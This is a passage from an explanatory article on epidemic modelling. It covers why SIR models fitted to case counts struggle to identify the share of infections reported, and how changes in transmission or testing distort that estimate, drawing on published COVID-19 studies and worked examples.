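| π | 0.30 | 0 |
| β, which here equals R0 | 1.9 | 1.33 |
| β/p | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| β(1 − π) | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Share of population infected in the outbreak | 32% | 45% |
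| Share of population reported as cases | 13% | 13% |

The second set in the paper is slightly different, with p = 0.24 and β = 1.14, apparently because of an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the theorem. Those values satisfy the condition on β/p, but they make β(1 − π) equal to 1.14 instead of 1.33, so the curves would not match. They would be correct if 40 percent of the population had been immune.

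A forecaster who wrongly assumes that nobody was immune will therefore underestimate both p and β by a factor of 1 − π. This error does not affect the forecast of reported cases, because the two curves coincide for the whole epidemic, but it matters a great deal for estimates of total infections and for vaccination. The share of people who must be immune to prevent an epidemic is 1 − 1/R0, which is 47 percent in the first column and 25 percent in the second.

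### Adding one survey

The theorem implies that if the forecaster learns any one of β, p and π from another source, the case curve determines the other two. Bergström, Favero and Britton tested this on 100 simulated epidemics in a population of 10,000, using the values in the first column above. They took the early growth rate and the final number of reports from the reported cases. They then added a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people, either before the outbreak to measure prior immunity, or at its peak to measure what share of infectious people had been reported.

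| | True value | Average estimate with immunity survey (standard deviation) | Average estimate with survey at the peak (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.40 | 0.407 (0.037) | 0.399 (0.025) |
| π | 0.30 | 0.298 (0.016) | 0.282 (0.079) |
| β | 1.9 | 1.898 (0.091) | 1.884 (0.274) |

Both surveys gave roughly correct estimates on average, but the estimates of β varied three times as much with the survey at the peak. Bergström and colleagues attribute this to the fact that few people are infectious at any one time, whereas 30 percent of the population had prior immunity.

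A real survey at the peak would probably estimate p less precisely than the table suggests. With these parameters, only about 2.5 percent of the population is infectious at the peak, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 infectious people. An estimate of p from 25 people should have a standard deviation of about 0.1, four times the published figure.

The test also used the final number of reports, which a forecaster does not have during an outbreak. Bergström and colleagues leave open how well the method would work with only the data up to the peak.

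### When the infectious period is unknown

The theorem assumes that γ is known. For a new disease it may not be, and before the peak β and γ are hard to estimate separately, even if p is known exactly.

Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, simulated an epidemic in a population of 10 million with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, so that R0 was 3. They added noise to the daily infections, fitted β and γ, and repeated this 1,000 times. The fits used the correct p, which was 1, and 120 days of data, up to about the peak, but the estimates of R0 still ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. When β was too high, γ was too high by nearly the same amount, so their difference, the growth rate, was accurate.

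Their mathematical analysis explains the pattern. While nearly everyone is susceptible, raising β and γ by the same amount a changes the susceptible share of the population by only about

(a/(β − γ)) × (exp((β − γ)t) − 1) × I(0)/N

Of all changes to the two parameters of the same overall size, this one has the smallest effect on the epidemic's course. Melikechi and colleagues found by numerical checks that this approximation holds until about 80 percent of the way to the peak. They also proved a limit on its error, but that limit is much looser.

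They then calculated how often a statistical test would detect a wrong pair of values. Suppose the epidemic is 60 days old, halfway to its peak, every infection is reported and the noise is about 20 percent. By their formula, the best possible test at the usual 5 percent significance level would have only an even chance of distinguishing the true R0 of 3 from an R0 of 2.2 or 6.7. This is optimistic because the analysis assumes that I(0) is known. The change in the susceptible share comes from a change in the height of the curve, which a forecaster who also had to estimate I(0) could cancel by adjusting I(0).

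Melikechi and colleagues also fitted the model to New York City's reported cases from 29 February to 14 March 2020, using a range of assumed values for p. Some of the results are below, with the growth rate and infectious period that they imply:

| Assumed p | β per day | γ per day | β − γ | Infectious period | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.69 | 19.03 | 0.66 | 1.3 hours | 1.03 |
| 0.05 | 4.82 | 4.22 | 0.60 | 5.7 hours | 1.14 |
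| 0.10 | 2.20 | 1.58 | 0.62 | 15 hours | 1.39 |
| 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 2.2 days | 2.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 4.2 days | 3.58 |

The growth rate is almost the same in every row, while R0 ranges from barely above 1 to more than 3.5. From p = 0.1 upwards, the product p × β is also nearly constant, at about 0.21 to 0.22. This follows from the early-growth formula if I(0) is the same in every fit, because p × β × I(0) has to match the height of the case curve. The last row has the most realistic infectious period, four days, but that doesn't establish its value of p, because a different assumption about I(0) would have paired four days with a different p.

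### Data from a complete wave

Counts from a whole epidemic contain more information. In *Ambiguity in identifying parameters of an SIR model*, Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke (2026) prove that perfect data from a complete SIR epidemic determine both R0 and the infectious period, even if p is unknown.

They use what they call the decay-growth ratio. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at a rate of γ(R0 − 1). At the very end they decline at a rate of γ(1 − R0 × s), where s is the share of people who were never infected. Dividing the rate of decline by the rate of growth cancels γ:

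decay-growth ratio = (1 − R0 × s)/(R0 − 1)

Since s depends only on R0, each value of the ratio corresponds to exactly one R0. For example, an R0 of 2 leaves 20 percent of people uninfected and gives a ratio of about 0.59. Under-reporting doesn't affect the ratio, because multiplying a curve by a constant p leaves its growth and decline rates unchanged. R0 also determines the share of susceptible people who were infected. Dividing total reports by that share gives the effective population, which is pN if everyone was susceptible at the start. So a forecaster who knows N and prior immunity can determine p from perfect counts without outside knowledge of γ.

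Real data are much less informative. Shayak and colleagues fitted the SIR model to the Omicron waves of COVID-19 in New York City and London in the winter of 2021–22, leaving out two weeks around the holidays in London. In each city they found two very different sets of parameters that gave almost the same curve:

| City | Infectious period (days) | R0 | Effective population | Error of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
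| New York | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1,709,000 | 6.4% |
| New York | 25.6 | 5.5 | 1,040,000 | 5.9% |
| London | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2,421,000 | 12.7% |
| London | 29.1 | 5.3 | 1,009,000 | 11.7% |

In New York, every infectious period between 2.9 and 25.6 days gave an error of about 6 percent. The longer period fits slightly better in both cities, although an average infectious period of nearly a month is implausible for Omicron.

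The estimates of p vary less than those of R0. Each city had about 8.8 million people, so if all of them had been susceptible, p would be 0.19 or 0.12 in New York and 0.28 or 0.11 in London. The range is limited because the total number of reports is known and the number of people infected can't exceed the population. But many people already had some immunity. If only half the population could catch Omicron, all four values of p would double.

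Noise is only part of the problem. Shayak and colleagues also fitted the model to a noise-free simulated epidemic with an R0 of 2 and an infectious period of seven days, while deliberately setting the infectious period to the wrong value:

| Infectious period (days) | R0 | Effective population, relative to truth | Error of fit | Final rate of decline per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (true value) | 2.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.085 |
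| 2 | 1.27 | 2.00 | 3.1% | 0.114 |
| 10 | 2.43 | 0.91 | 0.7% | 0.072 |
| 20 | 3.78 | 0.83 | 1.2% | 0.045 |

With a two-day infectious period, the fitted p would be twice its true value, but the curve is off by only 3 percent. The four curves differ clearly only in the tail, where cases are few. In a real outbreak, other things also affect the tail. For instance, the New York series ends when a new subvariant was replacing the original Omicron strain.

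A second theorem in the same paper shows that, for any R0 above 1, some SIR epidemic matches a given total number of reports, average date of infection and spread around that date. A modeller can scale the curve to match the total, shift it to match the date and stretch it in time to match the spread, without changing R0. These three figures therefore cannot be used to rule out any R0 above 1, although the resulting curve may not fit the daily counts well.

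### When transmission changes

So far β has been constant. If caution or restrictions lower it, a low p is no longer needed to explain a slowdown.

Demongeot and Magal prove a general version of this. They let the transmission rate vary freely over time and show that, for a wide range of reporting fractions, some path of β reproduces a smooth case curve exactly. If g is the growth rate of infectious people on a given day, the required β is approximately:

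β(t) = (g(t) + γ)/(1 − K(t)/(pN))

In the city of one million, suppose growth is zero after 50,000 cumulative reports. If p is 0.1, half the population has been infected, and the formula gives β = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, the same as at the start. If p is 1, only 5 percent have been infected, and β must have fallen to 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. The case curve fits equally well whether depletion stopped the growth or people nearly halved their contacts.

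Demongeot and Magal call it "hopeless" to estimate the reporting fraction p from this class of model. For mainland China's first wave, with about 67,000 reported cases, they found only that p had to be above roughly 0.00004. This bound adds no information, because p can never be below cumulative reports divided by the population N, which is about 0.00005 here.

If a forecaster assumed a constant β, the end of that wave would imply that most of the country had caught the virus within a few months, which the forecaster could reject as absurd. The same mistake would be harder to notice in a city where a fifth of people might plausibly have been infected.

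### Diseases at a steady level

Many endemic diseases never produce a large wave that uses up the susceptible population. Models of these diseases often leave out susceptible people. In those models, the reporting fraction p can affect only the scatter of the counts and the correlation between one period and the next.

Bracher and Held (2020), in *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models*, studied a model of this type. Expected cases in each period depend on a constant inflow from outside and on the previous period's actual and expected cases. Actual cases follow a negative binomial distribution around this expectation, and each case has the same independent chance of being reported. Bracher and Held show that for any such series with a reporting fraction p, the model can produce the same mean, variance and correlations with any higher reporting fraction, up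 to 1, if its other parameters are adjusted.

The two versions differ slightly, so in principle a very long series might be enough to tell them apart. Bracher and Held simulated 1,000 under-reported series of 100 periods each, with randomly chosen parameters. For each series, they compared the log-likelihood of the true model with that of a matching model that assumed complete reporting. The difference was below 0.1 in 73 percent of cases and below 1 in 97 percent. The usual threshold for rejecting a value of a single parameter is a difference of about 2, so one could almost never tell from the counts that reporting was incomplete.

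Slater and Bebeziqi could estimate the reporting fraction, p, for Saarland only by assuming Poisson scatter. For rotavirus in Berlin, Bracher and Held allowed for more scatter and used an estimate of p from an earlier study, 4.3 percent. Their estimate of the reproduction number then varied over the year from 0.72 to 1.02, compared with 0.56 to 1.00 when they assumed complete reporting. They expect little benefit from correcting for under-reporting when predicting future counts.

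### Why other studies do estimate p

Trejo and Hengartner's estimates for eight countries and Kalachev and colleagues' success with simulated epidemics do not contradict the theorems above, because both groups made assumptions that supply the missing information. The table lists the assumptions that make p identifiable in an SIR model and what happens if they are wrong.

| Assumption | Effect on the fitted p if it is wrong |
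|---|---|
| N is the number of people who could be exposed | The counts determine pN, so an N that is twice too large halves p |
| Nobody was immune at the start, or the immune share is known | If the model ignores immunity, p is too low by a factor of 1 − π |
| The infectious period is known | A period that is too short makes p too high |
| β is constant | If caution or restrictions slowed the epidemic, p is too low |
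| p is constant | A change in testing can look like depletion, or hide it |
| The data extend past the point where depletion shows | Many values of p fit about equally well |

Kalachev and colleagues did not need to know the infectious period in their simulations because their data covered a whole epidemic with almost no noise, which is close to the perfect data in Shayak and colleagues' first theorem. Their 15-hour infectious period for COVID-19 in Missoula County is similar to the fits with short infectious periods for New York and London.

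Trejo and Hengartner fixed the recovery times and had a long series for a new virus, so their estimates depend mainly on the assumption that β and p are constant. The case counts cannot confirm this assumption because, by Demongeot and Magal's theorem, a model with a different p and a changing β could have fitted the same curves at least as well.

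## How does the fitted fraction change as an outbreak grows and slows?

While cases grow exponentially, the fitted reporting fraction, p, depends mostly on the forecaster's prior and on noise. When growth slows, a model with a constant transmission rate, β, can explain the slowdown only by a shortage of susceptible people, so the fitted p falls until the model implies enough infections to cause that shortage. After the peak, the estimate usually settles, though not necessarily on the right value.

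In the earlier example, a city of one million has a β of 0.4 and a γ of 0.2 per day, and nobody is immune at the start. By the time the city has 10,000 cumulative reports, the growth rate of the number of infectious people has fallen from 0.20 to 0.12 per day.

### During growth

Suppose that p really is 0.05 and that depletion alone slows the epidemic. A forecaster who knows β and γ measures the growth rate to within 0.01 per day and works out which values of p are compatible with it:

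| Cumulative reports | True growth rate | Share of population infected, given the measurement | Values of p that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.199 | up to 2.7% | 0.004 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.192 | up to 4.5% | 0.02 to 1 |
| 2,000 | 0.184 | 1.5% to 6.5% | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| 5,000 | 0.160 | 7.5% to 12.5% | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.120 | 17.5% to 22.5% | 0.044 to 0.057 |

For the first 1,000 reports, the counts rule out only very low reporting fractions. A forecaster who also has to estimate β would need to wait longer.

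A Bayesian fit still produces an estimate during this time. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, the median estimate after 100 reports is about 0.5. If the prior is uniform on a logarithmic scale, so that the fraction is as likely to be between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1, the median is about 0.06. The second estimate happens to be close to the true fraction, but the data don't support it any more than they support 0.5.

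Uniform priors can also favour a low p without the forecaster intending it. Early counts determine only the product of p and I(0), the initial number of infectious people. Suppose this product is between 9 and 11. If p is 0.1, I(0) can range from 90 to 110, and if p is 0.01, it can range from 900 to 1,100, so ten times as many values of I(0) fit the lower p. With wide uniform priors on both quantities, the posterior density of p is therefore proportional to 1/p, the same form as the logarithmic prior.

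Trejo and Hengartner describe the same problem using two series. One is the number of reported people who are still infectious, and the other is that number multiplied by the share of the population not yet reported as cases. In their model, new reports are a weighted difference between the two series, and they prove that β and p are identifiable if the series are not proportional. In the example, the share not yet reported is 0.9999 after 100 reports and 0.99 after 10,000. The series are never exactly proportional, so the theorem applies from the start, but early on the fit must estimate p from a difference of one part in ten thousand.

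### When growth slows

At 10,000 reports, with β held at 0.4, growth of 0.12 requires a susceptible share of (0.12 + 0.2)/0.4 = 0.8. The other 20% of the population, or 200,000 people, must have been infected, so p = 10,000/200,000 = 0.05. Fitting β along with p gives much the same answer, because the early growth rate has already fixed β at about 0.4.

But suppose the city reports every infection, and growth slowed because people cut their contacts by a fifth. One percent of the population has been infected, yet a constant-β model can match the slowdown only if about 20 percent has been. The fitted p is therefore about 0.05, when the true value is 1.

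The size of this error depends on when people react:

| Cumulative reports when contacts have fallen by a fifth | Fitted p (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.36 |

The fit requires roughly the same number of hidden infections whether a city responds early or late, but a city that responds early has fewer reported cases. Its fitted reporting fraction is therefore much lower, which makes its surveillance look much worse than that of a city that responds late.

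### Three outbreaks with the same case counts

At least three different outbreaks could have produced the example's first 10,000 reports:

- **Low reporting.** p is 0.05, β has stayed at 0.4, and a fifth of the population has been infected.
- **Contacts fell, then held.** Reporting is complete. People have gradually cut their contacts by a fifth, which brings β down to 0.32, and it stays there.
- **Contacts keep falling.** Reporting is complete and β has also come down to 0.32. It has lately been dropping by about 0.01 per day, and it goes on doing so for 16 more days, until it reaches 0.16.

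All three have about 4,400 reported people still infectious and about 1,400 new reports a day. In each of them an infectious person currently infects about 1.6 others. Running the SIR equations forward from this point gives:

| | Low reporting | Contacts fell, then held | Contacts keep falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections so far | 200,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Daily reports in 7 days | 1,700 | 3,100 | 1,900 |
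| Daily reports in 14 days | 1,000 | 6,300 | 1,400 |
| Peak in the number infectious | in 9 days | in 37 days | in 11 days |
| Final total of reports | 40,000 | 640,000 | 61,000 |
| Final total of infections | 800,000 | 640,000 | 61,000 |

Another week of data identifies the outbreak in which contacts held steady, because its daily reports more than double. The other two are harder to tell apart, since their daily reports differ by about a tenth after that week and their peaks are two days apart. Yet one infects 13 times as many people as the other. The larger outbreak leaves most of its city immune, while after the smaller one about 94 percent of people can still catch the disease, and a second outbreak could infect roughly 700,000 people if they resume their normal contacts.

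The forecaster will also refit the model as new reports arrive. This table shows the p that a model with β fixed at 0.4 needs in order to match the latest growth rate:

| | Low reporting (true p 0.05) | Contacts fell, then held (true p 1) | Contacts keep falling (true p 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| In 7 days | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| In 14 days | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| In 28 days | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.08 |

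A fit to the whole series would change more slowly than a fit to recent counts, because it also gives weight to older counts. Where contacts held steady, the estimated reporting fraction p rises each week, which should warn the forecaster that something other than depletion of susceptible people slowed the outbreak. There is hardly any warning where contacts keep falling, because the effect on case counts still resembles depletion and small increases in p make up the difference.

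### After the peak

Because R0 is 2 in this example, a constant-β fit must put total infections at about 500,000 on the day of the peak and about 800,000 at the end of the outbreak. Within those limits, the reporting fraction p can change only as fast as reports accumulate, and most reports have already arrived.

So the estimate steadies even when it is wrong. In the outbreak where contacts keep falling, the fitted p is 0.06 at the peak. Matching the final total of 61,000 reports to 797,000 infections gives 0.08, less than a tenth of the true value. In the outbreak where contacts hold steady, the same calculations give 0.75 at the peak and 0.81 at the end. Most of the error is gone by the end because depletion did stop that epidemic.

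The fitted p is about as stable over several weeks of refitting in the outbreak where it is wrong by a factor of 16 as in the one where it is right, so its stability gives a forecaster little reason to trust it. An antibody survey on the day of the 10,000th report would be far more informative. Out of 500 randomly chosen people, about 100 would have been infected if reporting was low, and about 5 if it was complete.

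### Africa's first weeks of COVID-19

In *Estimation of epidemiological parameters and ascertainment rate from early transmission of COVID-19*, Han, Bragazzi and colleagues (2023) fitted p in the growth phase for 54 African countries. They used each country's case counts from its first reported case until restrictions became strict. Their estimates of the share of infections reported averaged 5.4 percent and ranged from 0.02 percent in São Tomé and Príncipe to 30.4 percent in Libya.

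Han and colleagues had very little data. In 36 of the countries, the period before strict restrictions was shorter than 14 days, and they extended it to 14. From this data they estimated twelve quantities per country, including the reproduction number, separate reporting rates for severe and mild infections, and the number of people in each stage of infection at the start. They fitted daily and cumulative counts together, but the cumulative counts add no information to the daily ones.

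One of the twelve, the relative infectiousness of severe cases, had a uniform prior from 1 to 1.5. Its estimates averaged 1.25, the midpoint of that range, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 across countries. The data probably contributed little, and the estimates from all 54 fits reflect the prior, although Han and colleagues suggest that the agreement between countries reflects a property of the virus.

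The estimates of p moved away from their priors. The reporting rates and the shares of severe and asymptomatic infections all had uniform priors from 0 to 1, which together imply an average p of 25 percent. Part of the drop to 5 percent may come from the wide priors on initial infections, which favour a low p, as described above. These priors allowed the initial number in each stage of infection to be as large as the whole population.

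Flat case counts could have had a similar effect. In São Tomé and Príncipe and in Togo, reported cases stayed low and the authorities did not update them. The model required a reproduction number of at least 1 and some infectious people at the start, so infections had to continue in the model. It could fit the flat counts only if almost no infections were reported, and the estimated p is 0.02 percent in both countries. Reporting may have stopped while the virus spread, but a few imported cases who infected nobody would have produced the same counts.

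The estimates for Seychelles are also hard to believe. According to the fit, about 64,000 of the country's roughly 100,000 people had already recovered before official reporting began.

Han and colleagues used case counts as their only data on infections, but they compared their results with outside evidence. For South Sudan, they estimated that 0.06 percent of infections were reported. They call this consistent with an antibody survey in the capital, Juba, which found that less than 1 percent were reported. However, a true value just under 1 percent would also fit the survey, and it would be more than ten times their estimate. It is entirely plausible that reporting was poor in many of these countries, but the ranking of countries by p deserves little trust.

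### China before and after 23 January 2020

*Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus*, the study of China by Li, Pei and colleagues, also covered a period too early for depletion to reveal p, as in the African fits. Its final version estimated about 17,000 infections in the whole country between 10 and 23 January. But the study had better data. It fitted daily cases from 375 cities together with travel between them, using 2018 records from Tencent's location service aligned with the 2020 holiday.

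Travel data help estimate p. If we know how many people left Wuhan, the number of outbreaks they started elsewhere indicates how many people in Wuhan were infected, and comparing that with Wuhan's reported cases gives p. In the preprint's equations, people with documented infections do not travel between cities, so only those with undocumented or still latent infections carry the virus from one city to another.

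The fitted p was 14 percent for the period before 23 January, with an interval of 10 to 18 percent. Li and colleagues first tested the method on simulated outbreaks and found that it could recover p and the infectiousness of undocumented cases separately. They also report that infection rates among foreigners evacuated from Wuhan support the estimate. Between the preprint and the final version, p stayed at 14 percent, although the estimated number of infections fell from about 29,000 to 17,000.

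Other growth-phase estimates were lower. In *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)*, Read, Bridgen and colleagues (2021) estimated that 5.0 percent of infections in Wuhan were reported between 1 and 22 January. Their interval, 3.6 to 7.4 percent, does not overlap with that of Li and colleagues, though Li and colleagues' estimate covers the whole country rather than one city.

On 23 January the authorities closed off Wuhan, and transmission soon slowed. Li and colleagues refitted their model to the later counts:

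| | 10–23 January | 24 January–3 February | 24 January–8 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 14% | 65% | 69% |
| β per day, for documented cases | 1.12 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Reproduction number | 2.38 | 1.34 | 0.98 |
| Delay before confirmation | 9 days | 6 days | 6 days |

The fitted p rose as the epidemic slowed, whereas it falls in a constant-β model. It could rise because β was estimated again for the later period, so fewer contacts could account for the slowdown. With a constant β, the reproduction number could have fallen from 2.38 to 0.98 only if about 59 percent of the population had been infected.

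Surveillance improved in these weeks, as rapid tests became more widely available and people had heard of the disease. Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, estimated that three successive changes to China's case definition raised the share of infections detected by factors of 7.1, 2.8 and 4.2. Two other models also found an increase. *Estimating effects of intervention measures on COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan* links it to the supply of test kits and more sensitive diagnostic criteria. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* uses data on deaths and recoveries as well as cases.

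| Study | Area | Earlier p (95% interval) | Later p (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | China | 14% (10–18%) | 65% (60–69%) from 24 January |
| *Estimating effects of intervention measures* | Wuhan | 11% (1–43%) | 28% (4–62%) from 26 January, 49% (7–79%) from 12 February |
| *Transmission dynamics and control measures* | Mainland China | 3.5% (1.7–8.3%) | 36.6% (26.1–55.4%) from 19 January |

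The rise in p to 65 percent is much less certain. In the preprint, Li and colleagues changed the prior for p from a range of 0.02–0.8 to 0.2–1.0 for the later period, to represent better detection. That expectation was reasonable, but the new range started the fit from values above the earlier estimate of 14 percent. If laboratories used their new capacity to confirm a backlog of people infected before 23 January, those reports could also have inflated the fitted p for new infections.

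*The Rate of Underascertainment of Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Infection* gives a lower figure. It used tests given on arrival to all passengers on Japanese evacuation flights to estimate that 9.2 percent of infections in Wuhan had been reported as of 29 January, with an interval of 5 to 20 percent. The two results can both be roughly right, because some of those passengers probably caught the virus before 23 January and Wuhan may have differed from the rest of the country. Li and colleagues advise caution about their later estimates, because control measures and people's readiness to seek care kept changing.

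### Delhi and India

In Delhi, a large share of the population caught the virus, so the depletion of susceptible people could have provided information about p. Bhattacharyya, Kundu and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating false negative tests in epidemiological models for SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, fitted a model that separates infected people into those who test positive, those who wrongly test negative and those who never get a test. The model allowed both β and the probability of being tested to change between lockdown phases.

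Bhattacharyya and colleagues expressed the result as an under-reporting factor, the number of infections per reported case, or 1/p. Using data up to June 2020, they put the factor at 34 to 53 on 10 July, so p was about 2 to 3 percent. Using data up to December, they put it at 13 to 22 on 23 January 2021, so p was about 5 to 8 percent. The ranges come from varying the share of infections the test is assumed to detect from 70 to 100 percent. They don't include statistical uncertainty, which the researchers chose not to report.

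Antibody surveys, which played no part in the fit, gave similar values:

| | 10 July 2020 | 23 January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | 109,140 | 633,739 |
| Tests carried out | 0.75 million | 10.3 million |
| Share of tests positive | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| People with antibodies | 22.9% | 56.1% |
| Infections per reported case, from the model | 34–53 | 13–22 |
| Infections per reported case, from the surveys | 30–42 | 17–21 |

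Reporting probably did improve, because testing increased. The improvement was also larger than these cumulative factors suggest, because the January figure still includes all the infections missed before July. Between the two dates, Delhi reported 525,000 new cases and, according to the surveys, had about 6.6 million new infections. That is one report for every 13 infections, compared with one in 42 up to July.

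But the model's estimate of under-reporting did not always fall as testing increased. Under the assumption that tests detect 70 percent of infections, the under-reporting factor rose from 34 on 1 June 2020 to 49 on 20 June, while the number of daily tests also rose. Infections may have grown faster than testing, or the fit may have changed for some other reason.

The surveys are also an imperfect check. Three more rounds, in August, September and October, found antibodies in 28.4, 24.1 and 24.7 percent of people. The share of people ever infected cannot fall like that, so either antibodies faded or the samples differed. The authorities also released few details of how they carried out the first and fifth surveys, the two in the table.

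The same model did less well for India as a whole. Purkayastha, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of five epidemiological models for transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in India*, fitted it to national data up to 15 October 2020, alongside four others. Three of the five estimate unreported infections. Here are their results for 31 October, with the average error of their forecasts of cumulative reported cases up to the end of the year:

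| Model | Counts used in the fit | Total infections | Infections per reported case | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPHIRE, first developed for Wuhan | Cases | 578 million | 71 | 2.25% |
| SEIR-fansy, the model used for Delhi | Cases, recoveries and deaths | 59 million | 7 | 2.29% |
| Imperial College London model | Deaths | 37 million | 4.5 | – |

SAPHIRE and SEIR-fansy forecast reported cases about equally well, although their estimates of total infections differ by a factor of ten. None of the three totals fits the national antibody surveys. A survey in August and September found antibodies in 6.6 percent of people aged ten and over, or nearly 90 million people if the same share holds for the whole population. By December and January the figure for adults was 21 percent, only half the share that SAPHIRE had estimated for October. The case counts constrained SAPHIRE's estimate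 only loosely, with an interval of 46 million to 1.1 billion infections.

Both models allowed β and reporting to change in each of ten periods. This avoids the false drop in p that a constant β produces. But a flexible β can also account for any slowdown without depletion, which leaves p almost as poorly determined as during growth. The fit then depends on the starting assumptions. For SEIR-fansy, Purkayastha and colleagues found that the assumed initial number of people with latent infections had the largest effect on the estimate of unreported cases.

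The starting assumption for SAPHIRE was that 10 percent of infections were reported in March. Raising this value from 7 to 14 percent cut the estimated infections per reported case on 31 October from 117 to 0.07. The lower figure is impossible because it implies more reported cases than infections. The estimate still depended heavily on the assumption about the first few weeks, even after seven months of daily counts covering a national wave of more than eight million reported cases.

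## What if reporting itself changes during the outbreak?

When the reporting fraction, p, changes during an outbreak, reported cases grow faster or slower than infections. A model with a constant p can't represent this, so fitting it changes the estimate of the transmission rate, β, or of the number of hidden infections instead. Forecasters can let p vary, but they can't tell a change in p from a change in β using case counts alone.

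### The growth rate of reports

Suppose i(t) people catch the disease on day t and a share p(t) of them enters the counts. Leaving delays aside, daily reports are c(t) = p(t) × i(t), so ln c = ln p + ln i. Taking the slope of each term gives:

growth rate of reports = growth rate of infections + (dp/dt)/p

If p doubles in 14 days, the last term is ln 2/14, or about 0.05 per day. The table shows what a forecaster who assumes a constant p would conclude, with a recovery rate γ of 0.2 per day:

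| True growth rate of infections | Growth rate of reports | True reproduction number | Estimate with constant p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| −0.05 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

In the last row, infections are halving every two weeks and the reports are flat.

Such a rise can't last, because a p of 0.1 that doubles every 14 days reaches 1 in less than seven weeks. A two-week forecast made on the day the rise stops will be double what it should be, because it assumes the extra 0.05 per day in the growth rate will continue.

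When p stops rising, the epidemic also appears to slow. Suppose that in the earlier city of one million, with β = 0.4, p has just doubled from 0.05 to 0.1 and has now stopped rising. The city has 1,000 cumulative reports and about 12,000 infections. Growth in reports drops from 0.25 to 0.20 per day, although transmission has not changed. In a model with constant p and β, susceptible depletion accounts for this drop only if there have been about 72,000 infections, so the fitted p is about 0.014.

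Even a steady improvement in testing can produce a false slowdown. *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19* includes a simulated epidemic in which the share of infections detected rises from 5 to 15 percent over 40 days. If that rise is linear, it adds 0.05 per day to the growth rate of reported cases at the start but only 0.017 at the end, because the daily increase stays the same while p grows.

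### Testing at full capacity

Laboratories can also run out of tests. Suppose a region of 20 million people can carry out 1,000 tests a day. A fifth of infected people seek a test, and so do 500 people a day with other illnesses. Once demand exceeds capacity, chance decides who gets one. Infections grow at 0.20 per day throughout:

| Day | New infections | Tests | Share positive | Reports | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
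| 0 | 500 | 600 | 17% | 100 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 2,030 | 906 | 45% | 406 | 0.20 |
| 14 | 8,220 | 1,000 | 77% | 767 | 0.09 |
| 21 | 33,300 | 1,000 | 93% | 930 | 0.03 |

After the laboratories reach capacity, reports in this example grow at a rate of 0.20 × (1 − share of tests that are positive) per day. By day 21 that rate is only 0.014, and the curve looks almost flat.

If the forecaster's model has a constant p and a flexible β, the fit will put the current reproduction number at about 1.07, when it is really 2. If β is constant too, the model can match the flat curve only by estimating that about a third of the region, or 6.7 million people, has already caught the disease, when the true number is about 167,000. A forecast of flat case counts may still be accurate while the laboratories are at capacity, but hospital admissions will be quadrupling every week.

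New York State may have had a milder version of this problem in March 2020. *Course of the first month of the COVID 19 outbreak* reports that case growth settled to a relatively low exponential rate towards the end of the month, and discusses whether infections had slowed or testing had distorted the counts. The number of tests had been rising, but at one point more than 70 percent were positive.

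### Correcting for the number of tests

Reported cases are the number of tests multiplied by the share that are positive, so the growth rate of cases is the growth rate of tests plus that of positivity. *Benchmarking the Covid-19 pandemic across countries and states in the USA* uses this decomposition. *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe* subtracts the growth rate of tests from that of cases to estimate the growth rate of infections. This assumes that the reporting fraction p is proportional to the number of tests.

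In Victoria, Australia, the number of daily tests fell by about a third between 10 July and 10 August 2020. If reported cases scale with the number of tests, this lowered the growth rate of cases by about 0.013 per day. *The introduction of a mandatory mask policy*, a study of cases in that month, found higher growth rates for positivity than for cases, both before and after masks became compulsory. But the change in growth between the two periods was similar on either measure. A steady drift in testing shifts the growth rate of cases by the same amount in both periods, so it cancels out when they are compared, but it doesn't cancel out of a forecast.

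The correction can be too large or too small. If a health authority doubles testing by adding people who are very unlikely to be infected, reports hardly change but positivity halves, so infections appear to have halved. In the capacity example, the number of tests is constant after day 14, so there is nothing to subtract and the corrected growth rate is still far too low. The odds of a positive test (positives divided by negatives) would work better in that example, because they grow at exactly 0.20 per day as long as the number of people seeking tests for other illnesses stays the same.

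### Ways to let p vary

The simplest option is to give p a different value before and after a known date, such as the day a health authority changes its case definition. If p jumps from 0.1 to 0.2 overnight, daily reports double once and then grow at the same rate as before, whereas a lasting change in β alters the growth rate from then on. Modellers can therefore estimate the size of the jump from counts before and after the date, provided that β did not change at the same time. That is hard to assume because governments often expand testing in the same weeks as they impose restrictions.

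If nobody knows when reporting changed, p can follow a random walk, in which each week's value is the previous week's plus a random step. The forecaster again works with log(p/(1 − p)) and chooses or estimates the typical step size. Steps that are too small make the model slow to react to a change in testing, while steps that are too large make p follow the noise in the counts. Another option is a smooth curve. *Integrative modelling of reported case numbers and seroprevalence reveals time-dependent test efficiency* represents detection rates by splines, curves built from short pieces, with joins two weeks apart.

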